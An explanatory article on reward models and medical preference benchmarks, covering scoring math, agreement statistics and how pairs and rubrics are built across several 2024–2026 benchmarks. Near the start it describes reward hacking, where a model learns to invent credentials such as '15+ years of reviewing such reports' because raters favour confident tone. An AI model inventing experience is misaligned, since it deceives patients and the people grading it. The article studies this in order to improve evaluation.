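# Reward models for clinical language models: building medical preference benchmarks and judging what they measure

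## What a reward model does and what a preference benchmark tests

A reward model is a program that judges a language model's answers to questions, either by scoring each answer or by choosing the better of two. Developers of clinical language models, which answer medical questions from patients or clinicians, use these judgements to train and compare their models. A medical preference benchmark tests the reward model. It consists of questions with two answers each, which physicians have ranked, and it measures how often the reward model picks the answer that the physicians picked.

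*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes a case that shows why someone would need a reward model. A man writes about his 29-year-old wife, whose last pregnancy the couple ended because of limb body wall complex, a severe malformation of the fetus's trunk and limbs. They now have the report of a blood test that screens for chromosomal disorders, but they cannot reach their doctor, so he asks whether it is positive or negative. The report lists a risk of 1 in 12,000 for Down syndrome and 1 in 58,000 for two rarer disorders, trisomies 18 and 13, all below the test's cut-offs.

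Answer A calls the risk low. It adds that limb body wall complex generally has no chromosomal cause, so the relevant test is the scan at 18 to 20 weeks, and it refers the couple to their doctor. Answer B also reads the numbers correctly. It is warmer and takes the couple's fear seriously, but it bases its reassurance on "15+ years of reviewing such reports", a false claim because a language model has no such experience.

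An answer key for this question would contain only "low risk", and both answers would pass. Every line added to the key would require a clinical judgement about, for example, how much it matters that the blood test cannot detect the earlier malformation, how much comforting frightened people is worth, or how heavily to penalise an invented career. Geng and colleagues rank A first because B includes an invented career. They also suspect that raters who give one overall verdict might well prefer B, since people tend to favour a confident tone. A model trained on such verdicts could learn to make up credentials, which would be reward hacking (raising the reward without improving the quality it stands for).

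### What the judgements are for

Reward models are best known for their use in training clinical models. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the policy model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this loop and its usual safeguard, a penalty for differing too much from the model as it was before training. Geng and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question and rewarded each one relative to the other seven.

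A reward model can also improve answers without changing the policy model's weights. In best-of-N sampling, the policy model writes N answers to the same question, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. In *UltraMedical*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used one medical reward model both to label fresh answers from their own medical model for further training and to select among sampled answers.

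The third use is grading, where the reward model replaces a physician who would otherwise read thousands of free-text answers. In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) name all three uses for medical models that read images. A scoring error in best-of-N sampling spoils the answer to one question, and an error in grading distorts a published result. In training, the policy model can learn the error and repeat it for every patient with a similar question.

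### Kinds of grader

The most common reward model is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into one number. This design needs little compute to run and is easy to use in training. However, it combines accuracy, tone and safety into a single score, so nobody can tell from the score which of them raised or lowered it.

Other reward models read two answers side by side and return a preference. PairRM-LLaMA3-8B, one of the models Geng and colleagues tested, works this way. This method suits a benchmark made of pairs, but it becomes laborious with many candidates because eight answers to one question make 28 possible pairs.

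An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict, so it needs no special training. The judge in *ConRub-Med* (2026) receives a question, one answer and a numbered list of criteria, and must reply yes or no to each criterion. Its instructions allow a "yes" only if the answer states or clearly implies the content and the content is medically correct; "related background is not enough". Developers can also train a model to write a critique before its verdict, which makes it a generative reward model. Such training often checks only the verdict, as the comparison of methods in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) shows. A model can then learn to pick the right answer while giving a bad reason for it.

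A verifier can check a model's response against a reference answer when one exists. In *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), the model earns its reward on closed medical questions by exactly matching the known answer, while a grader scores its responses to open-ended questions against a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. Exact match leaves little room for dispute, but it checks only the final answer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) raises the objection that a model may name the right drug without having checked kidney function, allergies or interactions. A verifier that checks only the drug will reward that response, even though skipping those steps could lead to the wrong drug for another patient.

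Process reward models address this by scoring each step of the reasoning, whereas outcome reward models score only the whole. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests process reward models on correct chains of reasoning and corrupted copies. In one corrupted chain, the reasoning invents the result of a blood test for alpha-fetoprotein, a tumour marker, and relies on it three steps later, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. Checking only the final diagnosis would miss the error. Scoring each step should catch it, but this is not yet reliable. The process reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on such data still missed nearly half of the errors in which the reasoning omitted a necessary earlier step, and about a third of those in which it omitted a safety check.

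In practice the types overlap. *MedUPS* (2026), for instance, uses an LLM judge that also has a reference answer to hand.

### How comparisons become scores

Physicians find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to put a number on either, yet most training algorithms want a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength r and that the probability of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

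P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that A will win 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 69%, of such comparisons. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give about 95%.

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would also give 69%. A reward of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and comparing raw scores from two reward models isn't useful. Even within one model, training compares only answers to the same question, so it doesn't determine how an answer about a rash should score against an answer about chest pain.

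Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a question and two answers. An annotator has marked one answer "chosen" and the other "rejected". The annotator may be a physician or, much more cheaply, another language model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 score answers from eight models to about 100,000 medical questions. They kept every pair of answers with different scores, which gave them roughly 1.8 million pairs.

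For each pair, the training program computes both scores and then a loss, −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), which is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one. In the example above, the loss is 0.37 if the physician chose A and 1.17 if the physician chose B. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. The update is scaled by one minus the probability that the model had given to the physician's choice, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so the model learns most from the pairs it gets wrong. Over many pairs, the score differences gradually come to fit the labels as closely as the model allows. Because the score is a function of the text, the model can also score answers that nobody has compared.

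This is logistic regression on differences in score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the result is a proxy fitted to comparisons, not an absolute measurement, a caution that is relevant to medical reward models.

The comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than the other. The loss has the same form whether the rejected answer contains a lethal dose or a clumsy opening sentence. Geng and colleagues criticize medical preference data for this. Meta partly addressed the problem for its Llama 2 models by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss, which required the model to score answers further apart when raters saw a large difference between them. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit had shrunk. Its experience with general models does little to settle whether the benefit would also shrink in medicine, where the differences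 in harm are much larger than in ordinary chat.

### What a preference benchmark counts

Most medical benchmarks test whether a model can answer questions. Ding and colleagues call this testing models as solvers, and they argue that it shows little about how well the same models judge other models' answers. Their results support this, at least for questions about medical images. On Med-RewardBench, a set of 1,026 image questions, models built for medicine, such as HuatuoGPT-Vision, struggled to do better than guessing when choosing the better of two answers. Med-RewardBench is easily confused with Medical RewardBench, a set of 777 text pairs that Zhang and colleagues released the year before.

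The standard measure on such benchmarks is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%, so a reward model at 60% is only 10 points above chance. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a general benchmark, mostly sets one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25% and leaves more room to tell models apart.

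Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. Scores of 1.2 against 0.4 and of 0.81 against 0.80 each count as one success, although the first pair would affect the policy model far more in training. Malik and colleagues partly address this with questions that have several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and keep the differences among the right answers smaller than the gap between the right and wrong answers. Medical questions also often have several acceptable answers, and a benchmark that forced a choice between two good ones would mostly measure taste.

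The alternative to comparing is pointwise grading, where each answer gets its own mark. The judge in *MedUPS* gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities: whether the answer is correct, as specific as the reference, grounded in the facts of the case, and complete. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = (3 × correct + specific + 2 × grounded + complete) / 14

An answer with full marks on all four criteria scores 1. An answer that is correct, specific and complete but rests on invented findings scores (6 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 14, or 0.71. It ranks above a fully grounded answer that earns one point on each of the other three criteria, which scores (3 + 1 + 4 + 1) / 14, or 0.64. The developers set the weights in advance and did not test how much the results depend on them. Pointwise marks from human raters can also be inconsistent, because one physician's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Asking raters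 to compare answers avoids that problem, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

### Agreement beyond chance

Pointwise grading marks each criterion as "met" or "not met". The raw percentage of agreement between two raters, or between a grader and a physician, can be a very misleading check on these verdicts because much of the agreement can arise by chance. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of criteria as met at random. They would both say "met" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both say "not met" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of criteria.

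Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance,

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If the two raters actually agree on 88% of criteria, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33, only a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The physicians who checked reasoning steps for Zheng and colleagues agreed less often, on 84.7% of steps, but their kappa was higher, at 0.69. That kappa implies chance agreement of only about 50%, because their labels split far more evenly between right and wrong.

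*Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* lists sensitivity to prevalence, or how common each category is, among kappa's limitations and advises against comparing kappas across studies. Agreement statistics also differ in how they define chance agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* sets out several definitions, the simplest of which imagines raters who toss a fair coin. On that definition, the 88% agreement above becomes 0.76. Gwet's AC1, which *MedRealMM* (2026) reports for its medical judges, uses another definition and would give about 0.85. Because the same ratings can produce such different values, a reader who sees an agreement figure of 0.8 should check which statistic was used before judging whether it is high.

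Macro F1 also addresses this problem, by giving the rare category as much weight as the common one. For "not met", precision is the share of the grader's "not met" verdicts that physicians agree with, recall is the share of physicians' "not met" verdicts that the grader also gives, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Zheng and colleagues use it, under another name, as their main score, with right and wrong reasoning steps as the two categories.

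A judge can have high raw agreement with physicians without being able to detect unmet criteria. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026), a study of an offline assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared several LLM judges with physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, a benchmark with physician-written rubrics. A dummy judge that always says "met" agreed with the physicians 85.2% of the time but found none of the unmet criteria. Its kappa is 0 and its macro F1 works out at 0.46. The judge that Ren adopted, gpt-oss-120b, agreed with the physicians less often, at 81.6%, but found 67.9% of the unmet criteria.

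Ren preferred gpt-oss-120b even though Llama-4 Maverick had a higher macro F1 (about 0.74 versus 0.70, calculated from Ren's figures). Maverick found only 44.6% of the unmet criteria, and gpt-oss-120b was preferred partly because its overall rate of "met" verdicts was closest to the physicians'. The preference seems defensible for a medical grader, because an unmet criterion may be a missing warning, and even a fair average does not show how many of those the grader misses.

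### What makes medicine hard to grade

A loose or inventive answer does little harm in casual chat, but medicine has a low tolerance for error. Ding and colleagues take this as the main reason medicine needs its own reward benchmarks, and general benchmarks do leave out much of what clinicians look for.

The people who can label the answers are also scarce. Geng and colleagues employed ten licensed physicians, each with at least five years of practice. Each item (a question, two answers and a check of each criterion) took about 30 minutes, so labelling all 795 test items once takes nearly 400 hours. They paid $4 an item, or $8 an hour, so labelling would cost far more in countries where doctors earn more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, built a dataset of roughly 100,000 labelled questions for about $20,000, spent mainly on calls to GPT-4. This difference in cost explains why language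 models, rather than doctors, label so much medical preference data.

Which answer is better can also depend on the patient. A drug that is right for most people with a condition may be wrong for someone with failing kidneys, an allergy or a second prescription, and the question may not mention any of these. Two preference pairs can contain the same two answers and correctly have opposite labels because their questions differ by one line of medical history.

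## Choosing the medical questions and pairing the answers

The difficulty of a preference pair depends on how its two answers differ. If one reply to the couple with the blood test had called the result positive and the other had called it negative, any grader that could compare 1 in 12,000 with the test's cut-off would have chosen correctly. Geng and colleagues' pair is harder because both answers are right about the numbers and the worse one sounds kinder. Developers therefore settle much of what a benchmark can measure before any physician labels a pair, when they choose the questions, the writers of the answers and the rule for pairing them.

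### Where the questions come from

Exam questions are a popular source because they are public and come with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues gathered about 410,000 questions and instructions from ten datasets, and later drew Medical RewardBench from this collection. About half are multiple-choice questions, a fifth concern research papers, and the rest are open-ended requests and dialogues. The group generated three of the datasets itself: harder variants of exam questions, new questions from medical textbooks, and instructions that expand on Wikipedia pages about biomedical concepts.

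An exam question usually has one best answer and includes every fact needed to find it, whereas a patient's message may omit the most important fact, such as an allergy. A benchmark built mainly from exam questions will therefore seldom test whether a grader rewards asking for missing information.

For Med-RewardBench, Ding and colleagues took image questions from five public datasets that cover radiology, tissue slides and general medicine. They drew 80 questions for each of 13 organ systems, 1,040 in all. A panel of medical professionals then rewrote or removed the unclear and irrelevant ones, which left 1,026. Drawing equal numbers keeps any one organ system from dominating the overall score, but the score then does not reflect how often doctors see each kind of image.

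The same question can enter a collection twice, since public datasets overlap and developers generate variants. Zheng and colleagues, who drew on seven medical question sets for MedPRMBench, normalised the wording of the questions and looked for matches between their training and test data. They found nine and removed them from the training data. This kind of matching can miss paraphrases. The UltraMedical collection, for example, contains about 51,800 harder exam variants derived from 10,200 original questions, or roughly five per original. Two variants of the same case could end up in the training and test data without sharing a full sentence.

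### Filtering by difficulty

Questions that every model answers correctly rarely produce an informative pair, so developers try to remove them. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and collected preference labels for the questions rated hardest in each dataset. These ratings only estimate difficulty, whereas the other two groups had models attempt the questions. Ding and colleagues gave each image question to five small models (about 1 to 3 billion parameters each) and kept the questions that fewer than three models answered correctly.

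Zheng and colleagues started with about 226,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini answer each one eight times, and kept those it got right no more than four times. Repeated attempts matter for multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the right answer. When the model can only guess among four options, a filter based on one attempt would discard about a quarter of the questions, while this filter would discard only about 3%, the chance of guessing right more than four times out of eight.

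All these filters measure how hard a question is to answer, but the benchmark is supposed to measure how hard two answers are to compare. If a patient on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, most small models would probably say no, and the filter would drop the question. Yet a grader comparing two replies that say no could still fail to prefer the one that also names the signs of bleeding that need urgent care. A question about a rare disease, by contrast, can pass the filter and then produce a pair that is easy to compare, if one answer names the disease and the other is off topic. The filter is an especially odd choice for Ding and colleagues, who themselves distinguish between solvers and judges.

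Difficulty filters also let through questions with wrong answer keys, because no competent model will match a wrong key. Zheng and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini never answered correctly because they considered many of them challenging cases. A later step gives some protection for questions that came without written reasoning. Three much stronger models took turns, for up to five attempts, until one reached the answer in the key. A question with a wrong key would seldom pass this step.

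### Who writes the answers, and which ones meet

The two answers in a pair may come from two models, from one model sampled twice, or from a human and a model. Developers can also pair a good answer with a deliberately worsened copy. Each method can introduce a shortcut, meaning a feature that correlates with the "chosen" label but is unrelated to medical quality. A grader that picks up the shortcut will score well without judging medical quality.

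Position is the easiest shortcut to remove. Ding and colleagues put the better answer first in 51.3% of cases, so a grader that always picks the first answer does little better than chance. Length is harder to remove because better answers are often longer, and developers must either match the lengths or discard the extreme cases. The writer's style is the hardest. If the better answer always comes from the same model, a grader can learn to recognise that model's phrasing, and shuffling the answers or controlling their length won't prevent this.

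### Keeping the test out of the training data

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test material, so that the model's score partly reflects memorization. The MedCheck review of 56 medical benchmarks lists uncontrolled contamination as a widespread problem in the field. In a preference benchmark, the question, the answers or the labels can leak into the training data.

A leaked question does less damage in a preference benchmark than in an exam if both explanations reach the same answer. A reward model that has memorized the answer must still compare the two newly written explanations. If only one explanation reaches the correct answer, the model can pick it from memory. Leakage is a real risk for well-known sets such as MedQA, whose questions are in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models do better on MedQA than on a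 broader exam set because their training data contain so many similar questions.

A subtler problem is that test answers can leak into the training data. Zhang and colleagues set their 1,000 candidate test pairs aside from the training data, but their collection has about 18 pairs for each question, made from the same eight answers. Holding out a pair keeps it separate only if the other pairs on that question are held out too. Otherwise a reward model could learn in training that answer A beats answer C and that C beats B, and then be tested on A against B.

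Zheng and colleagues also kept questions from the official training portions of MedQA and MedMCQA, another exam set, out of their test data, so that developers who train on those portions can still use the test. Other combinations of training and test data need to be checked for overlap. UltraMedical and MedPRMBench, for example, both draw on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, so if a reward model is trained on one collection, its training data may include questions from the other. An overlap check only compares files that the developers hold, so it cannot reveal what data a commercial model was originally trained on.

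### Ranking the answers of several models

To build Medical RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to rank the answers and had experts correct the ranking. The eight answers to each question came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, five open models and the group's own medical model. A newer version of GPT-4 generated a score and an explanation for each answer. The group then drew 1,000 pairs at random and sorted them by which models had produced the answers and how far apart the scores were.

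Three reviewers, each with at least three years of research experience in biomedicine, checked the pairs with the help of academic search engines. They were told to prefer the more accurate, useful and safe answer, and not to reward length for its own sake. Pairs were kept if at least two reviewers agreed on the label, and pairs with two wrong answers were removed. This left 777 pairs in four sets.

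| Set | Pairs | How the pairs arose |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 238 | GPT-4's answer against one from GPT-3.5 or a Mixtral model |
| Hard | 196 | Two answers with top or nearly top scores, from models such as GPT-4, Llama-3-70B and the group's medical model |
| Length | 180 | Llama-3-70B against the smaller Llama-3-8B, with equal length but a large gap in score |
| Human | 163 | Pairs on which the reviewers disagreed with GPT-4 |

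The style shortcut is most obvious in the easy set, because GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers. GPT-4 also ranked them, and language models tend to favour their own writing. Zhang and colleagues knew this and chose the newest version of GPT-4 as the judge, but using a newer version of the same model seems like weak protection against that bias. The length set is better designed. Its two answers come from the same family of models and are equally long, so a grader has to find the difference in the content.

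In the human set, the experts overruled GPT-4. If they reversed its ranking in every pair, as the description implies, a grader that always agreed with GPT-4 would score 0% on this set, 100% on the other three, and 79% overall. Graders trained on GPT-4's labels should therefore be at a disadvantage on this set. Yet the group's own reward model, which learned largely from such labels, agreed with the experts on 77% of it. Either the model did not learn GPT-4's mistakes or the set contains pairs other than simple reversals, but the paper does not establish which.

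The reviewers could also read GPT-4's explanation before they voted, so their agreement with it on the other 614 pairs is not independent evidence that GPT-4 was right. A persuasive explanation could have led a reviewer to miss an error. If that happened, experts judging without the explanations would have disagreed with GPT-4 more often than the human set shows.

### Drawing two answers at random

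Ding and colleagues compared answers in pairs instead of ranking them. They had twelve models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, answer each image question, then drew two of the answers at random. Three general practitioners chose the better one on each of six dimensions, such as accuracy and relevance, and a majority vote settled uncertain cases.

Twelve models make 66 possible pairings, so no single model always writes the preferred answer, and recognising a model's style helps much less than in the easy set above. The pairing also doesn't depend on a language model's judgement. However, the difference in quality between paired answers is left to chance. Some pairs will contain a good answer and a nonsensical one, and others will contain two that a doctor would consider interchangeable.

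Near-ties limit the score a grader can reach. If a fifth of the pairs have no real difference, their labels are effectively random. A perfect grader would then get the other 80% right and match half of the random labels on average, for a score of 90%. Random pairing can also put two wrong answers together, especially after filtering for difficult questions. Such a pair tests whether a grader can tell which mistake a doctor finds less bad, which is reasonable to test but is a different skill from recognising a correct answer.

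### Setting a counsellor's reply against a model's

*PRMB* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for counselling, where something the client said weeks earlier can make an otherwise harmless reply harmful. It covers cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured talking treatment in which clients learn to notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Its 118 six-session cases come from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a synthetic dataset called DiaCBT.

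Each question asks for the counsellor's next reply. The grader receives a summary of the client's state over earlier sessions, a summary of the current session so far, and the latest exchanges. The summaries keep the text short, but if they omit a detail from an earlier session, the grader can't notice when a reply contradicts it.

The chosen reply is the one the counsellor gave in the source case. To make the rejected reply, the researchers prompted one of ten language models to write one with a flaw that only an expert would spot. The flaws are based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as a therapist who does not listen or who belittles the client. Some of these don't suit a single reply well. The most frequent in the pairs, "increased problems after therapy", describes how a treatment turned out, and it is hard to see how one reply could contain it.

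The researchers discarded rejected replies that were obviously bad or whose length was far from the counsellor's, which left 6,948 pairs. A separate set of 6,945 questions compares the counsellor's reply with four model replies at once. These totals make the benchmark look more varied than it is, because each case supplies nearly 120 questions on average. A grader that misjudges one client could fail many of that client's questions.

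Three licensed practitioners checked 200 of the pairs and picked the intended reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them. Zhou and colleagues also report that the majority agreed with the intended label in 96% of pairs and that all three practitioners agreed in 84%. If exact, these figures imply that the practitioners chose the counsellor's reply unanimously in 160 pairs and by two to one in 32. In the remaining 8, all three preferred the reply that a model had written to be subtly harmful. That is a low error rate for labels that nobody assigned by hand, but about 4% of the full set may be mislabelled.

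The larger problem is that in every pair, the rejected reply comes from a language model and the chosen one from the source case. A grader that had learned to tell counsellors' prose from a chatbot's could do well without understanding therapy, and one that prefers a chatbot's polish would do badly for reasons unrelated to harm. The length filter addresses neither problem. The shortcut is slightly less useful in the DiaCBT cases, where the "counsellor" is also synthetic, but the labels there no longer rest on what a real practitioner said. A fairer test would also include harmless replies by the same ten models, so that a grader couldn't infer the label from who wrote the reply.

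### Labelling the steps in a chain of reasoning

MedPRMBench pairs a correct chain of reasoning with a corrupted copy, which serves as the rejected chain, for each of its 6,500 test questions. It labels every step in both chains, 113,910 steps in all. The two chains share most of their text, and the developers know where they introduced the differences.

The process begins with a correct chain of reasoning. One of the seven sources, MedCaseReasoning, supplies reasoning by experts. For the other six, language models wrote the reasoning, which had to reach the answer in the key. Zheng and colleagues turned this generated reasoning into a graph that links each clinical finding to what follows from it, and kept only the links that at least two of three models had extracted. In both kinds of chain, they marked the steps that matter for safety and the steps that later ones depend on, and used these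 marks to help decide where to put an error.

Each of the 14 error types alters the chain in its own way. The table lists six, with examples from the paper.

| Type of error | Alteration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information grounding | Invent a finding | Calling creatinine, a measure of kidney function, normal when the case gives no result |
| Step consistency | Add a contradiction | Stating that a patient has no fever, then blaming dehydration on a persistent high fever |
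| Contextual applicability | Ignore the patient's circumstances | Giving a child an adult dose |
| Safety awareness | Remove a safety check | Recommending high-dose anti-inflammatory drugs to a patient on warfarin |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | Delete a necessary step | Recommending a scan with contrast dye without assessing kidney function |
| Quantitative correctness | Change a number | Confusing milligrams with micrograms, a thousandfold error |

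For each question, a program selected one to three error types that suited the case, favouring those still scarce in the dataset. Three language models took turns writing the corrupted chains, some of which combine several errors. Another program then compared each corrupted chain with the original and marked every new or edited step as faulty. This corrected the models' own reports, which sometimes listed changes they had not made.

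The program discarded any chain in which no step had changed. This rule would also discard a chain that had only lost a step, because it would have no changed step to label. Omissions survive only where the model also reworded something nearby, so the benchmark probably contains few chains in which every remaining sentence is true and the danger comes only from what is missing.

Physicians reviewed nearly 15,000 candidate questions. They found mistakes in the supposedly correct reasoning in 12.2% of their reviews, more often when experts had written it (17.7%) than when models had (5.3%). A physician's correction took effect only if at least two of three language models supported it. Otherwise, the developers dropped the question, and they removed about 1,600 questions for this reason. The rule guards against one physician's idiosyncrasies, but it also removes cases where physicians and language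 models disagree, which are the cases an automated grader is most likely to get wrong.

The main score, PRMScore, is macro F1 over the steps of the corrupted chains. The chains average 9.6 steps, of which 3.3 are faulty. If a chain has ten steps and three faults, and a grader flags two of the faults and one sound step, its precision and recall on faulty steps are both 2/3, so its F1 on them is 0.67. On sound steps, precision and recall are both 6/7, so F1 is 0.86. The PRMScore is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.76.

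PRMScore leaves out the intact chains, so it does not measure how often a grader flags an error in a chain that has none. Zheng and colleagues report that rate separately. They also report how often a grader flags the first faulty step, since later errors may follow from it.

Two of their checks suggest that artificial errors leave traces. In one, a simple classifier based on word frequencies classified single steps without the question or the rest of the chain. On a sample in which faulty and sound steps had the same length and position, it reached a PRMScore of 67.6, compared with about 50 for guessing. Some of this gain is legitimate, because a false statement about a drug is false in any context. The rest may come from phrasing that the models use when generating errors.

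In the other check, Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one of similar length and kept the reasoning unchanged. The process reward model trained on their data gave the same verdict on 96.7% of steps. Many valid steps should have become invalid, because they now described findings that the new patient did not have. The model seems to judge most steps by whether they seem medically plausible in general, with little use of the patient's details, which is a serious weakness in a medical grader.

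All these labels depend on knowing where the error was inserted. A model's ordinary reasoning has no such record, so developers who want to train on it need another way to label the steps. A method from mathematics continues the reasoning many times from each step and counts how often it reaches the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues report that *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this method for undervaluing sound early steps. For example, a correct decision to rule out a clot in the lung would get a low score if the model then tended to misread the scan.

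Yun and colleagues check each step itself. Their system retrieves passages from clinical guidelines and the medical literature, and a language model judges whether the step agrees with them. This suits claims about drugs, doses and diagnostic criteria, if the search finds the right and current guideline. It should help less with invented findings, because no guideline can show whether this patient had a blood test for alpha-fetoprotein, and a step with a made-up result may still agree with the literature.

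### Pairing two answers from one model

In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) built answer pairs from HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric. A criterion can add or subtract points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. Qwen3-8B wrote answers to each question, and a stronger model scored them with the rubric. Once two answers to the same question differed in score by at least 0.1, the higher-scoring one became the chosen answer and the other the rejected one. The graders under test saw the question and both answers but not the rubric.

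Pairing two answers from the same model removes the authorship shortcut completely. It also comes closest to how developers use reward models. In training and in best-of-N sampling, a reward model scores several answers from one policy model, and it almost never compares a counsellor's answer with a chatbot's or GPT-4's answer with a much weaker model's.

The drawback is that the two answers can differ very little. If a rubric has a maximum of 50 points, one criterion worth 5 is enough to make a pair, and the grader must work out unaided which missing sentence lost the points. Yue and colleagues had developed written guidance that improved several graders on general benchmarks, but it gave only one of them a significant gain on these pairs. They attribute this to the medical knowledge required and to the similarity between two answers from Qwen3-8B.

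The labels are also less reliable than one might expect from physician-written rubrics, because a language model decided which criteria each answer met. The stopping rule makes that model's errors matter more. Suppose that all the answers to a question are equally good and that their scores contain random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two answers would then differ by 0.1 or more about 16% of the time. If the model writing the answers continues until there are five, the chance that at least two of them differ by that much rises to about 62%, and the resulting pair is labeled even though its answers are equally good. Scoring each pair again and keeping only those whose gap persists would remove many of these false pairs.

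## Writing criteria for accuracy, communication, completeness, context and instruction following

The points a rubric gives each criterion can determine which answer in a pair is labeled "chosen". Yue and colleagues took their rubrics from HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. Other developers have since reused HealthBench's criteria or built their own benchmarks partly in response to it.

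### HealthBench's design

Each of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a clinician, and the model under test writes the reply. The physicians who wrote the criteria came from 60 countries, and the conversations cover 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

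*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares HealthBench with its own Chinese benchmark. It reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. It also notes that language models generated most of the conversations, so most of the patients are invented.

Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes:

- emergency referrals
- context seeking, where the user has left out something important
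- global health, where the right advice depends on local diseases and resources
- health data tasks, such as summarising notes or interpreting laboratory results
- communication suited to the user's expertise
- responding under uncertainty
- response depth, or how much detail to give

A theme describes the situation, while a dimension describes the quality that a criterion tests. A conversation about chest pain could belong to the emergency theme and have criteria from all five dimensions.

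OpenAI also defined two subsets. HealthBench Consensus contains the 3,671 conversations with at least one criterion that physicians had validated by agreement. HealthBench Hard contains 1,000 conversations that the leading models of 2025 handled badly. In both, GPT-4.1 marks whether the reply meets each criterion. OpenAI checked these judgments against those of physicians.

### One question, five dimensions

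Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, define the five dimensions and show how they apply to answers from DR. INFO, a clinical assistant that their company sells. A made-up question makes the definitions easier to compare. Suppose a parent writes that a four-year-old weighs 16 kg and has a fever, asks how much paracetamol syrup to give, and wants the answer in one short paragraph. A rubric could include these criteria:

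| Dimension | Criterion | Answer that passes | Answer that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Gives a dose of 160–240 mg | "240 mg every six hours" | "480 mg every six hours" |
| Completeness | States the daily limit | "No more than four doses in 24 hours" | Gives only the dose and the interval |
| Context awareness | Recognises that the volume depends on the syrup's strength | "What strength is on the label?" | "Give 10 ml" |
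| Communication | Uses words a parent can follow | "Wait at least six hours before the next dose" | "15 mg/kg PO q6h PRN" |
| Instruction following | Keeps to one short paragraph | Three sentences | A page with headings |

Accuracy means that the answer is factually correct, fits current clinical knowledge and admits uncertainty where the evidence is unclear. Accuracy criteria are limited because their writer has to foresee the mistake. An answer that gave the right dose and then recommended aspirin as an alternative would pass the criterion above, even though aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children, which is rare but dangerous. A catch-all criterion against false statements would help, if the grader knew enough to apply it. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that selects and reruns medical benchmarks, does something similar in its own test of 312 diagnostic cases, where an answer passes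 only if its main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis it offers.

Completeness means that the answer includes everything essential, such as risks and next steps. Completeness criteria can't easily show when an answer includes too much. A reply with twenty warnings earns the point for stating the daily limit even if the parent never reads that far. Some HealthBench criteria address this by specifying where information must appear. In a conversation about a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop, one criterion gives 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two.

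Context awareness covers how the reply adapts to the user's role, region and earlier messages, and whether it asks for missing facts. HealthBench grades only one reply, so a model can earn the point for asking about the syrup's strength without showing that it would use the parent's answer correctly.

Communication quality means that the answer is clear, well organised and at the right technical level. It is largely independent of accuracy, since "give two big spoonfuls" is easy to follow but could be an overdose. Physicians write the criterion and GPT-4.1 applies it, so the verdict reflects a professional's idea of what a worried parent would understand.

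Instruction following means doing what the user asked, such as keeping to a format, without compromising medical safety. The safety condition makes this dimension harder to grade. In one HealthBench Hard conversation, a user demands a final cause for a headache and refuses to give more information. DR. INFO declined to name a cause and recommended seeing a professional. Ravichandran and colleagues gave this response full marks, although the user did not get what they asked for. That seems clinically right, since a criterion that required obedience here would have rewarded a guess.

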